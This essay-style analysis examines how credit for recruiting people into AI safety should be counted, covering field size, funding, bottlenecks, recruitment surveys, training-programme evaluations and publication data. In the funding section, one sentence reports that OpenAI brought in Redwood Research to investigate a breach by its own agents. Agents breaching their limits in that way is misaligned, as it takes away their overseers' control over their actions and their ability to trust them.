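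Some of the growth in AI safety clearly had causes outside the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide to careers in recruiting and training, attributes part of it to the surge of interest in AI that came with advanced language models. It also argues that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment. Both can be true, but an evaluator needs to know how much of the growth came from each.

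### Claims along a chain

Suppose two people join the field because of a paper, each of them brings in two more, and each of those brings in two more. That makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 people. The paper can be credited with all 14, each of the first two recruits with six, and each of the next four with two. These credits total 14 + 12 + 8 = 34, because the middle four recruits are counted twice and the last eight three times. Another round would bring the number of people to 30 and the total credits to 98, so the overlap gets worse as the chain gets longer.

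The multiplier can hide the same overlap. With r = 0.9, each person in a chain leads to ten people on average, counting themselves. If everybody claims credit for their ten, the claims add up to about ten times the actual number of people.

If nobody had another way into the field, the authors' claim to all 14 recruits is correct as a statement of counterfactual impact, but it can't be added to the other claims without counting some recruits more than once. When every link is necessary, the Shapley value divides credit for each recruit equally among everyone upstream. This gives the paper 6.67 recruits, the first two people 2.33 each and the next four 0.67 each.

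Other ways into the field quickly reduce the paper's impact. Suppose each recruit would have had a 50% chance of joining without the paper or person that brought them in. Without the paper, the field would lose, on average, one of the first two recruits, one of the next four and one of the last eight. The paper's counterfactual impact is therefore 3 people, although 14 can trace their careers back to it.

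### How large the field is

The best-known count of the field is rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the new data gives growth of 21% a year in technical staff since 2010.

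McAleese guessed each organization's staff numbers intuitively after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He assumed that every organization has had its present number of staff since it opened. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 technical safety staff in the data for 2010, the year it was founded. The 21% growth figure therefore reflects the opening of new organizations but not hiring by existing ones. When a reader objected that the figure for 2015 was too high, McAleese agreed and gave this assumption as the reason. Because the assumption inflates early figures, it makes growth look slower than it was.

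The present total is probably too low. One commenter noticed that the new analysis had raised the figures for earlier years and suggested that the current technical count might also be 50% to 100% too low. That would put the true number at roughly 900 to 1,200. In May 2026, another commenter extrapolated the combined total to about 1,400. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving expected even that to be an underestimate, because the 2025 count had missed staff at AI companies and relevant academics. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, found no reliable headcount for 2026.

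Definitions also differ. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who have taken part in courses by BlueDot Impact, a training organization, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That is most of McAleese's total of 1,100, and a single course provider is unlikely to have taught most of the field. The likelier explanation is that the field is considerably larger or that the two sources count different jobs.

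Funding seems to have grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's public grants for AI safety came to roughly $400 million in 2025. For 2026, it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from its main backer, Good Ventures, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). The actual increase may be smaller, since the 2025 figure leaves out unpublished grants. Rough estimates for the other main funders bring the 2026 total to about $1.8 billion, with some double-counting.

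Much more could follow from Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees also plan to give, but cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives.

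In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. One percent of that would equal Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants for 2025. It isn't clear how much of this money will go to alignment. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) notes that Anthropic intends its fund for other kinds of giving and will keep much of its own safety research inside the company.

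Little of the size of these sums is due to alignment research, since it depends on investors' expectations about AI products. But the research may have influenced where some of the donors want to give.

The loop can also run in reverse, since a fall in AI share prices could shrink the budgets of the people who check AI systems. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends partly on the value of those companies. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate a breach by its own agents. Effective altruism has already had one funding shock, when Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent backer, went to prison for fraud. The head of one charity told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder.

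### Bottlenecks

The scarcest input to a feedback loop limits how fast the field grows. Suppose 100 junior researchers want to join a field, ten senior researchers can each supervise five of them, and funders have money for 80 junior salaries. Only 50 juniors can join. A paper that attracts another $10 million or another 50 applicants doesn't raise that number, because nobody is available to supervise more juniors. If the paper instead attracts one more senior researcher, it adds that person's work and the work of five juniors. With 20 senior researchers, money would be the limit, and each extra salary would add one junior.

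Interviews by MATS Research suggest that alignment is short of supervisors. Even with funding, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so organizations hire people who need little supervision. MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, so they show what employers think the problem is but don't measure its size.

Junior candidates are plentiful by comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A paper that prompts one more person to apply will often only change who gets the place, and the gain is then how much better the new applicant is than the person they displace. That gain can still be large. 80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate for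 a job is often much better than the second best, and that organizations sometimes struggle to fill a post despite hundreds of applications.

People who can give money away well are scarce too. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. If they direct $1 billion a year, each directs $17 million to $33 million on average. Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the extra hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. The effect is again one of timing, so the grantmaker's counterfactual impact is the benefit of spending the $30 million one year earlier. That is much less than the benefit of the $30 million itself, unless the delay means the money arrives too late to matter.

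The writer Scott Alexander doubted this account. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, distributes millions of dollars using temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that worked. Muehlhauser replied that an organization may want money from other sources, may be able to use more but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, or may be waiting for a review. He also said that much of the new staff's time would go into finding founders for projects that did not yet exist, which takes far longer than judging applications.

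The commenter who had extrapolated the field to 1,400 people objected instead that 50 grantmakers would each cover 28 people, or about three organizations, which seemed a light load. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the comparison should include people who could work in the field if somebody funded them. The commenter was unconvinced, and suggested that plentiful money might be a reason for some grantmakers to move into direct work.

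Both sides could be right about different parts of the field. Muehlhauser acknowledges that money from other funders is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Coefficient Giving does not fund some categories of projects. For that kind of work, a donation may be worth a great deal and another willing recruit very little. Any estimate of the value of attracting a person or a dollar therefore has to specify the kind of work and the time.

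### The "meta trap"

If recruits bring in more recruits, it can seem that people should recruit instead of doing research, and that some should recruit recruiters. In *EA risks falling into a meta trap*, a post about effective altruism as a whole, Hurford (2015) worried about where this reasoning leads. "Meta" work here means promoting a cause or raising money for it instead of working on it directly. Hurford imagined a "Club Club" whose meetings are all about advertising the club and keeping its members. Its reproduction factor could be well above 1, and it would still do nobody any good.

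Hurford was also wary of plans that depend on a long chain of steps. In one plan, a staff member finds mentors, the mentors advise student groups, the groups recruit students, and the students later earn money and give it to charity. Hurford had funded a version of this plan and thought such plans could be worthwhile, but wanted people to examine them more closely the further they were from direct results. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of working, the whole chain has only about a one-in-three chance.

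In *Why we need more meta*, Todd (2015) replied to readers who had cited Hurford's post as a reason not to donate to meta-charities. Todd thought that the post's arguments didn't show there was too much meta work, and that most people doing such work already knew them. Todd worked at 80,000 Hours, which does meta work, but wrote the reply in a personal capacity.

In *Thoughts on the meta trap*, Shah (2016) considered a real Club Club unlikely, because some organization in the chain would have to change direction drastically for the chain to end in no direct work. An organization that supports many groups is also fairly safe from total failure, since the groups are unlikely to fail together. Shah was more concerned that overestimates of impact compound along a chain. If each of five organizations overestimates its effect on the next by 20%, the first will overestimate its final impact by a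 factor of about 2.5. Targets can make this worse. A student group that wants many people to sign a pledge to donate may attract them with free food and social pressure, and then lose them.

Shah's biggest worry was that meta organizations publish their average results. An organization tends to fund its best activities first, so the next dollar does less than the average. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, claimed to raise $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah would not have been surprised if, on the pessimistic assumptions, the next dollar raised less than a dollar. Shah still thought that most meta-charities should get more money. Neither Shah nor Hurford documented an actual case of one of these traps.

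Hurford compared meta work to sharpening an axe, which is sensible as long as there is time left to chop down the tree. A simple model shows how much depends on the time available. Suppose 100 people can either do research or recruit, and that recruiting increases their number by 20% a year. They all recruit first and then all switch to research:

| Years spent recruiting | Research-years if the work must end after ten years | Research-years if it must end after five |
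|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,152 | 432 |
| 5 | 1,244 | 0 |
| 8 | 860 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Recruiting for the first five years raises the total by about a quarter if ten years are available, but if only five are available, any full year of recruiting reduces it. A group that expects ten years, and so recruits for the first five, will have done no research if it gets only five. Hurford responded to this kind of uncertainty by aiming to split each year's donations equally between meta projects and direct work.

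In a comment on Hurford's post, Stefan Schubert agreed that growth has to stop eventually but thought the urgent question was how to divide effort now. He gave a lot of weight to acting early and suspected that most people are biased against meta work because its results are harder to see. Hurford replied that effective altruists seemed to have the opposite bias.

AI safety now appears to lean towards direct work. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train in AI safety research fellowships in 2026, against about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. It argues that many researchers should switch to recruiting and training. Its main example is BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven. If BlueDot's courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in the field 10% more likely to join, that would equal almost 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the calculation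 leaves out the time of mentors and others who helped the same people. But the calculation reaches a large number without assuming a long chain of recruitment, so it avoids most of Hurford's objections.

Hurford's last argument bears most directly on how much credit research should get. The charity evaluator GiveWell had put little effort into publicity and a great deal into the quality of its research, and the research had attracted many donors, including a large foundation. Hurford concluded that good direct work might be one of the best ways to grow a movement. Schubert agreed that direct work helps with recruiting, because it is much easier to explain, but thought the effect would fade quickly. He argued that once a movement has a few good examples to point to, another adds little. If that is also true of alignment, most of the recruiting value comes from the first few striking results.

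## What surveys say drew people into AI safety

In 2020 and again in 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people who had joined the field what drew them into it. In both surveys, respondents gave organizations and their programmes much more credit than they gave written work. The writers they named most often, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer, are known much more for arguments about what matters and why than for technical results.

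### The people who answered in 2020

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the first survey, and 217 took it. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, and each respondent could either receive $200 or direct it to a charity.

Advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and other fields suggested whom to invite. They were asked to pick people they would rather keep in the field than see $150,000 donated to their second-favourite organization. The funder also wanted people whose prospects it had come to rate more highly since mid-2017. The respondents were therefore a small, hand-picked group, and many worked on something other than AI. Some advisers worked at organizations the survey covered, which may have tilted the sample towards people those organizations had helped.

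Open Philanthropy then gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at how much good that person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with 100. One adviser set weights for everyone after reading career summaries and colleagues' comments, others entered their own figures where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results. A few people received much larger weights than the rest. The team stressed how uncertain these guesses were, but its main results barely changed when it left out the lowest-weighted 30% or so.

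A funder that cares about total impact has good reason to weight respondents, but the weights can build the funder's own opinions into the result. OpenAI scored much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. If the advisers gave those employees high ratings partly because they worked at OpenAI, the result is partly circular.

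### Four ways to count influence

Respondents first brainstormed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They picked the four most important factors. Later they went through a list of 34 organizations, written works and discussion venues, which the team called "influences". Open Philanthropy calculated four measures from the answers, each with and without weights:

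| Measure | What it counts | Did respondents see a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | How often an item appears among people's four most important factors | No |
| Mentions | The share of people who bring up an item anywhere in their brainstorming | No |
| Impact points | Ratings of how much each of the 34 influences helped or hindered | Yes |
| Top influences | How often an item appears among people's three most important influences | Yes |

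The top-factors question produced 867 listings, some as personal as "my mom". About 38% named a specific person, organization, work or venue. Another 11% clearly concerned effective altruism or related ideas but were too general to assign to anyone, such as "EA community".

The team calculated impact points by giving an influence 1 point for each respondent it had slightly helped, 3 for each it had helped and 10 for each it had helped a lot. Hindrances counted as −1, −3 and −10. If someone ticked two boxes, the team averaged the scores, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together came to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. The ranking depends on these values. A blog that slightly helped 40 people would get 40 points and rank above a workshop that helped three people a lot, which would get 30. If the top rating were worth 20 points, the workshop would get 60 and rank above the blog.

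The team split the credit for some listings equally between two parties. It did this for several programmes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, and for career coaching, where 80,000 Hours shared the credit with the individual coach. An equal split matches the Shapley value if both parties were necessary, but the team used it as a rule of thumb and did not estimate what either party would have achieved alone.

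Three of the four measures avoid double-counting by dividing a fixed total, but they don't estimate counterfactual impact. The team asked respondents whether something else would have had a similar effect, but none of the four measures uses the answers, so someone who would have joined anyway counts as much as someone who would not have.

Eli Rose ran the survey with Zabel. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, divides the credit roughly as follows:

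- Organizations received 40%.
- Specific people, through direct contact such as conversations, received 30%.
- Books, blog posts and other written works received 15%.
- Local groups and discussion venues received 10%.

These figures come from the top-factors measure and cover only the 38% of listings that the team could assign. Written works therefore received about 6% of all listings, or roughly 50 out of 867. They received a larger share of the credit, 20–30%, when respondents rated the 34 influences, while organizations received 60–70%.

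Some authors still did as well as whole organizations. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Singer each scored highly on several measures. Two of the three have written at length about the dangers of AI, so written arguments clearly brought in some respondents. Rose does not report a figure for technical papers, so we can't tell from these results whether experiments or theorems did too.

The highest-scoring of the 34 influences received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none received more than 10% of the total. The team had thought that a few efforts might be more than 100 times as influential as the rest. Most people seem to have had several influences, so it is hard to defend giving any one of them credit for a person's whole career.

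### How a list changes the answers

Open Philanthropy itself ranked 1st or 2nd on the two measures based on the list, but 13th or 15th on the two where respondents had to think of their own answers. Local groups ranked higher without the list, at 1st or joint 1st, than with it, at 4th or 7th.

Open Philanthropy also looked closely at 50 respondents. About 20% of them had named an organization, work or venue among their top factors but later passed it over for one they hadn't named before. A consistent respondent wouldn't do that, since anything that matters more than every other influence in a person's life should also matter more than the others on a list of 34.

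A list may remind people of real influences they had forgotten. It may also lead them to answer the easier question of whether they like a listed organization. The team could not tell which effect was stronger and recommended giving the four measures about equal weight. That is reasonable if the measures' errors are unrelated, but the two list-based measures share any bias the list introduced.

The team advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own rank, for two reasons. Respondents may have credited it for funding other items on the list, so a student group and its funder could both get points for the same help. Open Philanthropy also ran the survey and could see who gave which answer, so the many respondents who worked in fields where it was a major funder had a reason to rate it favorably.

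Rankings based on open questions have a different weakness in that they depend on very few people. CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute came 3rd to 5th on the unweighted top-factors measure, but each was named by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

Any paper missing from the list had little chance of scoring well on the list-based measures. Respondents could write in other items, but these made up only 6% of the top-influence listings.

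### The 2023 survey

Bergal published results from the second survey in March 2026, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. They named their top four influences without seeing a list. Of the 27 entries in Bergal's table, these are the most common and the ones most relevant to research and writing:

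| Influence | Respondents who named it (out of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
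| MATS | 6 | 2% |

None of the 27 entries is a technical research result. Redwood Research comes closest, but seven of the nine people who named it cited one of its training camps. Some people may have been crediting research when they named other research organizations or "Eliezer's writing", which could include technical papers as well as essays.

The table also leaves out anything that fewer than five people named. If 50 different papers had each persuaded two respondents, papers would have 100 mentions in total, more than university groups, but none would be listed. The table therefore shows that no single paper was a common influence, but not that papers together had little effect.

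Bergal's grouping of the answers also affects how important writing appears. Bergal put all university groups in one entry but gave six authors and the blog Cold Takes an entry each. Those seven entries total 106 mentions, compared with 82 for university groups, although some people may have named more than one author. The university groups probably differed quite a lot in impact. According to Rose, those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of all groups' impact in 2020.

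Bergal's headline figure is that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organization that her team was funding. Because each respondent could name four influences, the figure could be about this high even if the team funded only a fifth of the influences named. If each answer had an independent one-in-five chance of being something the team funded, 59% of respondents would name at least one (1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59).

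80,000 Hours now cites the survey as evidence that recruiting and training are effective, and says that "over 60%" of respondents named a specific project. Both figures may be right, since a count that included projects with other funders would be higher. But 80,000 Hours is the second most common answer in the table and receives money from Bergal's team.

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organizations whose influence it wanted to measure. If a student group passes on the names of its most successful members, many of them will mention the group. She also notes that respondents knew who was running the survey, which may have made them think of projects the team funded. She says the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

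### Research behind the programmes

Papers may have persuaded those who run the programmes, even if few people name a paper. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, gave Bergal a ranked list of his influences that shows how research can drop out of a survey. The first four were a university group, Ord's book *The Precipice*, a workshop and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The fifth was a reading group that introduced him to the ideas of the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. A question about his top four influences would have missed the reading group, and if it had asked for five, the credit would probably have gone to the group rather than to the research.

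Something similar happened with REMIX, a Redwood training camp that taught interpretability. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, attended it as a Harvard student and then applied for an internship at Redwood. He mainly credits fellow students who urged him to apply for things. The course was built on interpretability research, but someone recalling how they joined the field is likely to think of the course or the friends rather than the research.

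The research deserves credit for recruits like these only if the organizers couldn't have attracted as many people by teaching something else. Participants can't settle this because they saw only the course that took place, so it would be better to ask the organizers.

Researchers also provide much of what the programmes offer by mentoring participants. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. One wrote that the biggest benefit was quickly absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. Alumni credit the mentoring, though a mentor's research results may have made that mentor worth learning from.

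### People the surveys missed

Both surveys covered people who had joined the field or seemed likely to. Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories", with little about people who left or never started. For example, 82 people in 2023 named a university group. The survey data are consistent with a success rate of about 8%, if groups had reached 1,000 similar students, or 0.4%, if they had reached 20,000.

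The same gap also hides harm, because the sample would not include anyone whom a group or an essay had driven away entirely. Among those who did respond in 2020, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the impact points for nearly every influence. Respondents were more often negative about items associated with the rationalist community, which grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing, even though some of those items had a large positive effect overall.

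The survey also relied on respondents' memories of events as far back as their early teens, and on their guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Open Philanthropy mentions the view that people tend to overestimate how much particular events shaped their lives, especially less obvious ones. A retreat or a conversation makes a better story than two years of reading papers, so respondents may well recall the influence of programmes more readily than that of research.

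Most of the influences in the first survey date from 2015 to 2018, and most of those in the second from 2020 to 2022. Much of the experimental work on deception and other failures in language models came later, so neither survey can show how well that work draws people into AI safety.

### Bergal's case for capacity building

Bergal uses the surveys to support the argument that someone can almost double their lifetime contribution by spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of research, instead of spending that time on research themselves. The argument depends on how good the person's own research would have been and how easily others can be persuaded. Bergal thinks the surveys settle the second point, because they show that easy-to-run programmes regularly change people's careers.

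She concludes that many people now joining organizations such as Redwood, Apollo Research and Anthropic's safety teams could start, or help start, organizations that recruit and train others, and would have more impact if they did. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. When she joined the funder in 2021, she split her time between this work and technical safety grants, and came to think that this work had several times more impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the technical opportunities have improved a lot.

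The surveys give this argument only partial support. They show that people who joined often remember a programme as important, but a cost-effectiveness estimate also needs the hours and dollars spent per additional recruit. Julian Hazell, one of Bergal's colleagues, told her that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. A table like the one from 2023 would not distinguish him from someone who would never have joined without such help.

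Bergal also concedes that direct work "could have its own capacity-building benefits", for example by showing that an area has important work to do. She has no rigorous way to compare direct work with capacity-building work. This matters for her advice because a researcher who leaves to run a training programme gives up both the direct effects of the research and any recruits it would have brought in. Neither survey measured that loss, so neither can show that the move is worthwhile.

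Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told her he agreed that capacity building is underrated, but he thought it and research complement each other and wanted researchers to spend more time on it. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, described MATS and Redwood to her as two philosophies of how to get more safety research done. He found it very unclear which had worked better, though he thought MATS was at least competitive. MATS also relies on researchers from places like Redwood as mentors, so the two approaches are hard to evaluate separately.

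### Newer surveys of alumni

More recent surveys come mainly from training programmes. They are better suited to showing what a programme did for its participants than what first drew them to the field.

The 2024 MATS survey received replies from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four cohorts. Of these, 78% said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme, but the combined figure does not show how many chose "possibly", the weaker answer. The answers overlap, since 14% said MATS had sped up their publication by one to six months and 10% by more than six. Even so, 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to work in the field.

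Career figures from a survey can depend heavily on who replies. In this survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, independently or for an organization, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), a ratio of about 56 to 1. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS put the ratio at 8 to 1, based on its longer-term career data. Later cohorts and different job definitions could explain some of the gap, but alumni who had left for capabilities work may also have been less inclined to answer the survey.

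A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. According to the accompanying analysis, connections and résumés "dominate the list", although more respondents named skills than either. That conclusion is better supported if résumés, connections and references are counted together, with 75 mentions. The analysis also puts nearly everyone in most cohorts at an AI safety organization and well over half at a frontier AI company, so its job categories must overlap. It includes the caveat that people who did well were more likely to reply.

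Kairos, which runs a remote mentoring programme and supports university groups, reported in 2026 that about 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes. It called itself the "primary mediator" for a very large share of them. Many of those people probably also had help from 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact or MATS, each of which could make a similar claim.

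Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked how 17 talent programmes in the field measure their results in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. None had published a comparison with people who did not take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Every programme that reported what would have happened without it relied on participants' own estimates. Thomas-Walters suspected that programmes may be measuring how well they select people and presenting it as the effect of their training.

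The proposed remedy is to compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be similar, so a difference in their careers 18 months later would be good evidence that the programme had an effect. Programmes already have the application scores, and much of the career information is public. But most cohorts are too small to study alone, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

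Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to speed people into safety careers, and that Coefficient Giving had investigated the program's impact in detail but had not published the results. He resisted a separate suggestion to choose among the best applicants by lottery, because MATS mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants would not require a lottery.

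Another participant, who had worked with the training programme ML4Good, objected that three people in a cohort of 15 often matter more than all the others, and that a study of borderline applicants would not cover them. When a commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find another way into the field. Without data on what happened to strong people who never took part, either view could be right.

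A study of this kind would still leave research at a disadvantage because its effects are harder to test. Programmes reject some applicants, whom evaluators can use as a comparison group, but nobody has to apply to read a paper. Better evidence on programmes could therefore make research look less effective at drawing people in. An easy improvement would be to add a few questions to the next survey of recruits about which results they had read before they applied, which one made them take the field seriously, and when they would have joined without it.

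## What publication data show about recognition and growth

Surveys depend on people's memories of how they joined a field. Publication records avoid that problem because they show when a scientist first published on a topic and what they published before and after. But they don't show why the scientist took up the topic. To find a cause, researchers have to compare topics that were alike until something happened to one of them. One very large comparison of this kind concerns scientific prizes.

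### Topics that win prizes

In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) tested whether a topic grows faster after a scientist who works on it wins a prize. They linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, so some of these topics may have had little to do with the prize.

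They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had not won. As a group, the matches had grown like the prizewinners in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures that included papers, citations and new entrants. Jin and colleagues then compared how the two groups changed after the prize, a method known as difference-in-differences. Anything that speeds up both groups equally, such as a larger science budget, cancels out. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were ahead on all six measures:

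| Measure | Lead over matched topics after ten years |
|---|---|
| Papers | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who continue to publish on the topic | 55% |
| New entrants | 37% |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% in the discipline) | 47% |

The gap began to open in the year after the prize and had reached 17% to 30% after five years.

Jin and colleagues describe the 55% as better retention, but they counted the number of scientists who stayed, not the proportion. A topic with more newcomers will have more continuing scientists a few years later even if people leave it at the same rate as other topics.

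About 46% of the newcomers had never published before. The rest came from other topics, and many of the first-time authors would presumably have started on something else. If a topic gets 137 newcomers instead of 100, the extra 37 may therefore not increase the number of people in science as a whole. An alignment funder might still welcome that outcome, as long as its estimate accounts for the displacement.

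Individual topics also varied a lot around the averages. Only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matches, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so a prize only weakly predicts how a particular topic will fare.

### Funding and the type of prize

Jin and colleagues tested whether increased funding explains why topics grow after a prize, using the 2,853 topics that had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Before the prize, these topics had about as much NIH funding as their matches, or slightly less. Their funding stayed level afterwards, yet they outgrew the matches. The result held when the comparison included only matches that also had NIH funding.

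In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Uzzi rejects the belief that money drives science and says that "it is a prize that has that effect". His claim is stronger than the paper's, which describes the relationship as non-causal and cautions that the NIH result may not hold for other kinds of funding. This caution matters for alignment because much of the field's money comes from a few private funders, who can react faster than a government agency.

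Growth was greatest after prizes for recent work. An increase of one standard deviation in recency was associated with a 13.8% increase in the growth gap for new scientists and a 14.6% increase for citations. Prizes limited to one discipline and cash prizes were also associated with more growth, but the differences for citations were smaller, at 5.3% for single-discipline prizes and 1.9% for cash prizes. Uzzi's explanation is that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom with plenty of opportunities, whereas a prize for older work may suggest that the best opportunities are gone.

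### What matching can rule out

The prizewinning topics and their matches were equal in size, earlier growth, number of star researchers and how busy their disciplines were, so none of these factors explains why the prizewinning topics pulled ahead.

Comparing prizewinning topics with others that had the same past record can't rule out foresight by prize committees. Committee members read unpublished work, review grant applications and hear which laboratories are buying new equipment. If they choose a topic that they expect to grow quickly, it will outgrow topics with the same past record even if the prize itself has no effect. The finding about recent work fits this explanation as well as it fits Uzzi's, because a young topic has more growth ahead of it for a committee to foresee.

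Scientists moving from the matched topics to the prizewinning ones could also exaggerate the gap. Suppose a prizewinning topic and its match have 100 scientists each, and ten move from the match to the prizewinning topic. The prizewinning topic is now 22% larger than its match (110 against 90), although it has grown by only 10% and the total hasn't changed. Jin and colleagues found no unusual change in the matched topics after the prize, which suggests this effect was small.

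A more basic problem is that a prize often comes years after the result it honours, when the result has already attracted many of the people it will attract. The matching cancels out that earlier growth by pairing the topic with others that grew just as fast before the prize. The 37% is therefore only the extra growth that followed public recognition, with its ceremony and press coverage. Most alignment papers never get that kind of recognition, so an evaluator can't use this figure to estimate how many newcomers a good paper attracts.

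### How fast safety research has grown

The available data on AI safety are mostly simple counts of papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) counted safety papers as part of a critique of the field's neglect of racism. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

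| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers grew 3.6-fold. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the whole period, but that explains little of the increase. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025.

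The growth rate depends heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition, close to the one in AI companies' own safety policies, which covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition for many of the same conferences. When Silva and Oduro screened 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, they classed only 27% as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

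The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts subjects such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning as AI safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and growth of 315% over those years. In ETO's *AI safety*, a table of results by country, American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 and Chinese output by 365%. All of these increases are far smaller than Silva and Oduro's 38-fold rise in five years. An evaluator who picks a definition after seeing the figures can therefore make the field's growth look modest or very rapid.

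### Other causes of the rise

Even the narrow count doesn't show how much of the growth came from safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies that sell chatbots need researchers to find and fix dangerous behaviour, and technical safety staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 by McAleese's count. The public also heard much more about AI risk, for example through the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Each of these, as well as good safety research, could have led to more safety papers.

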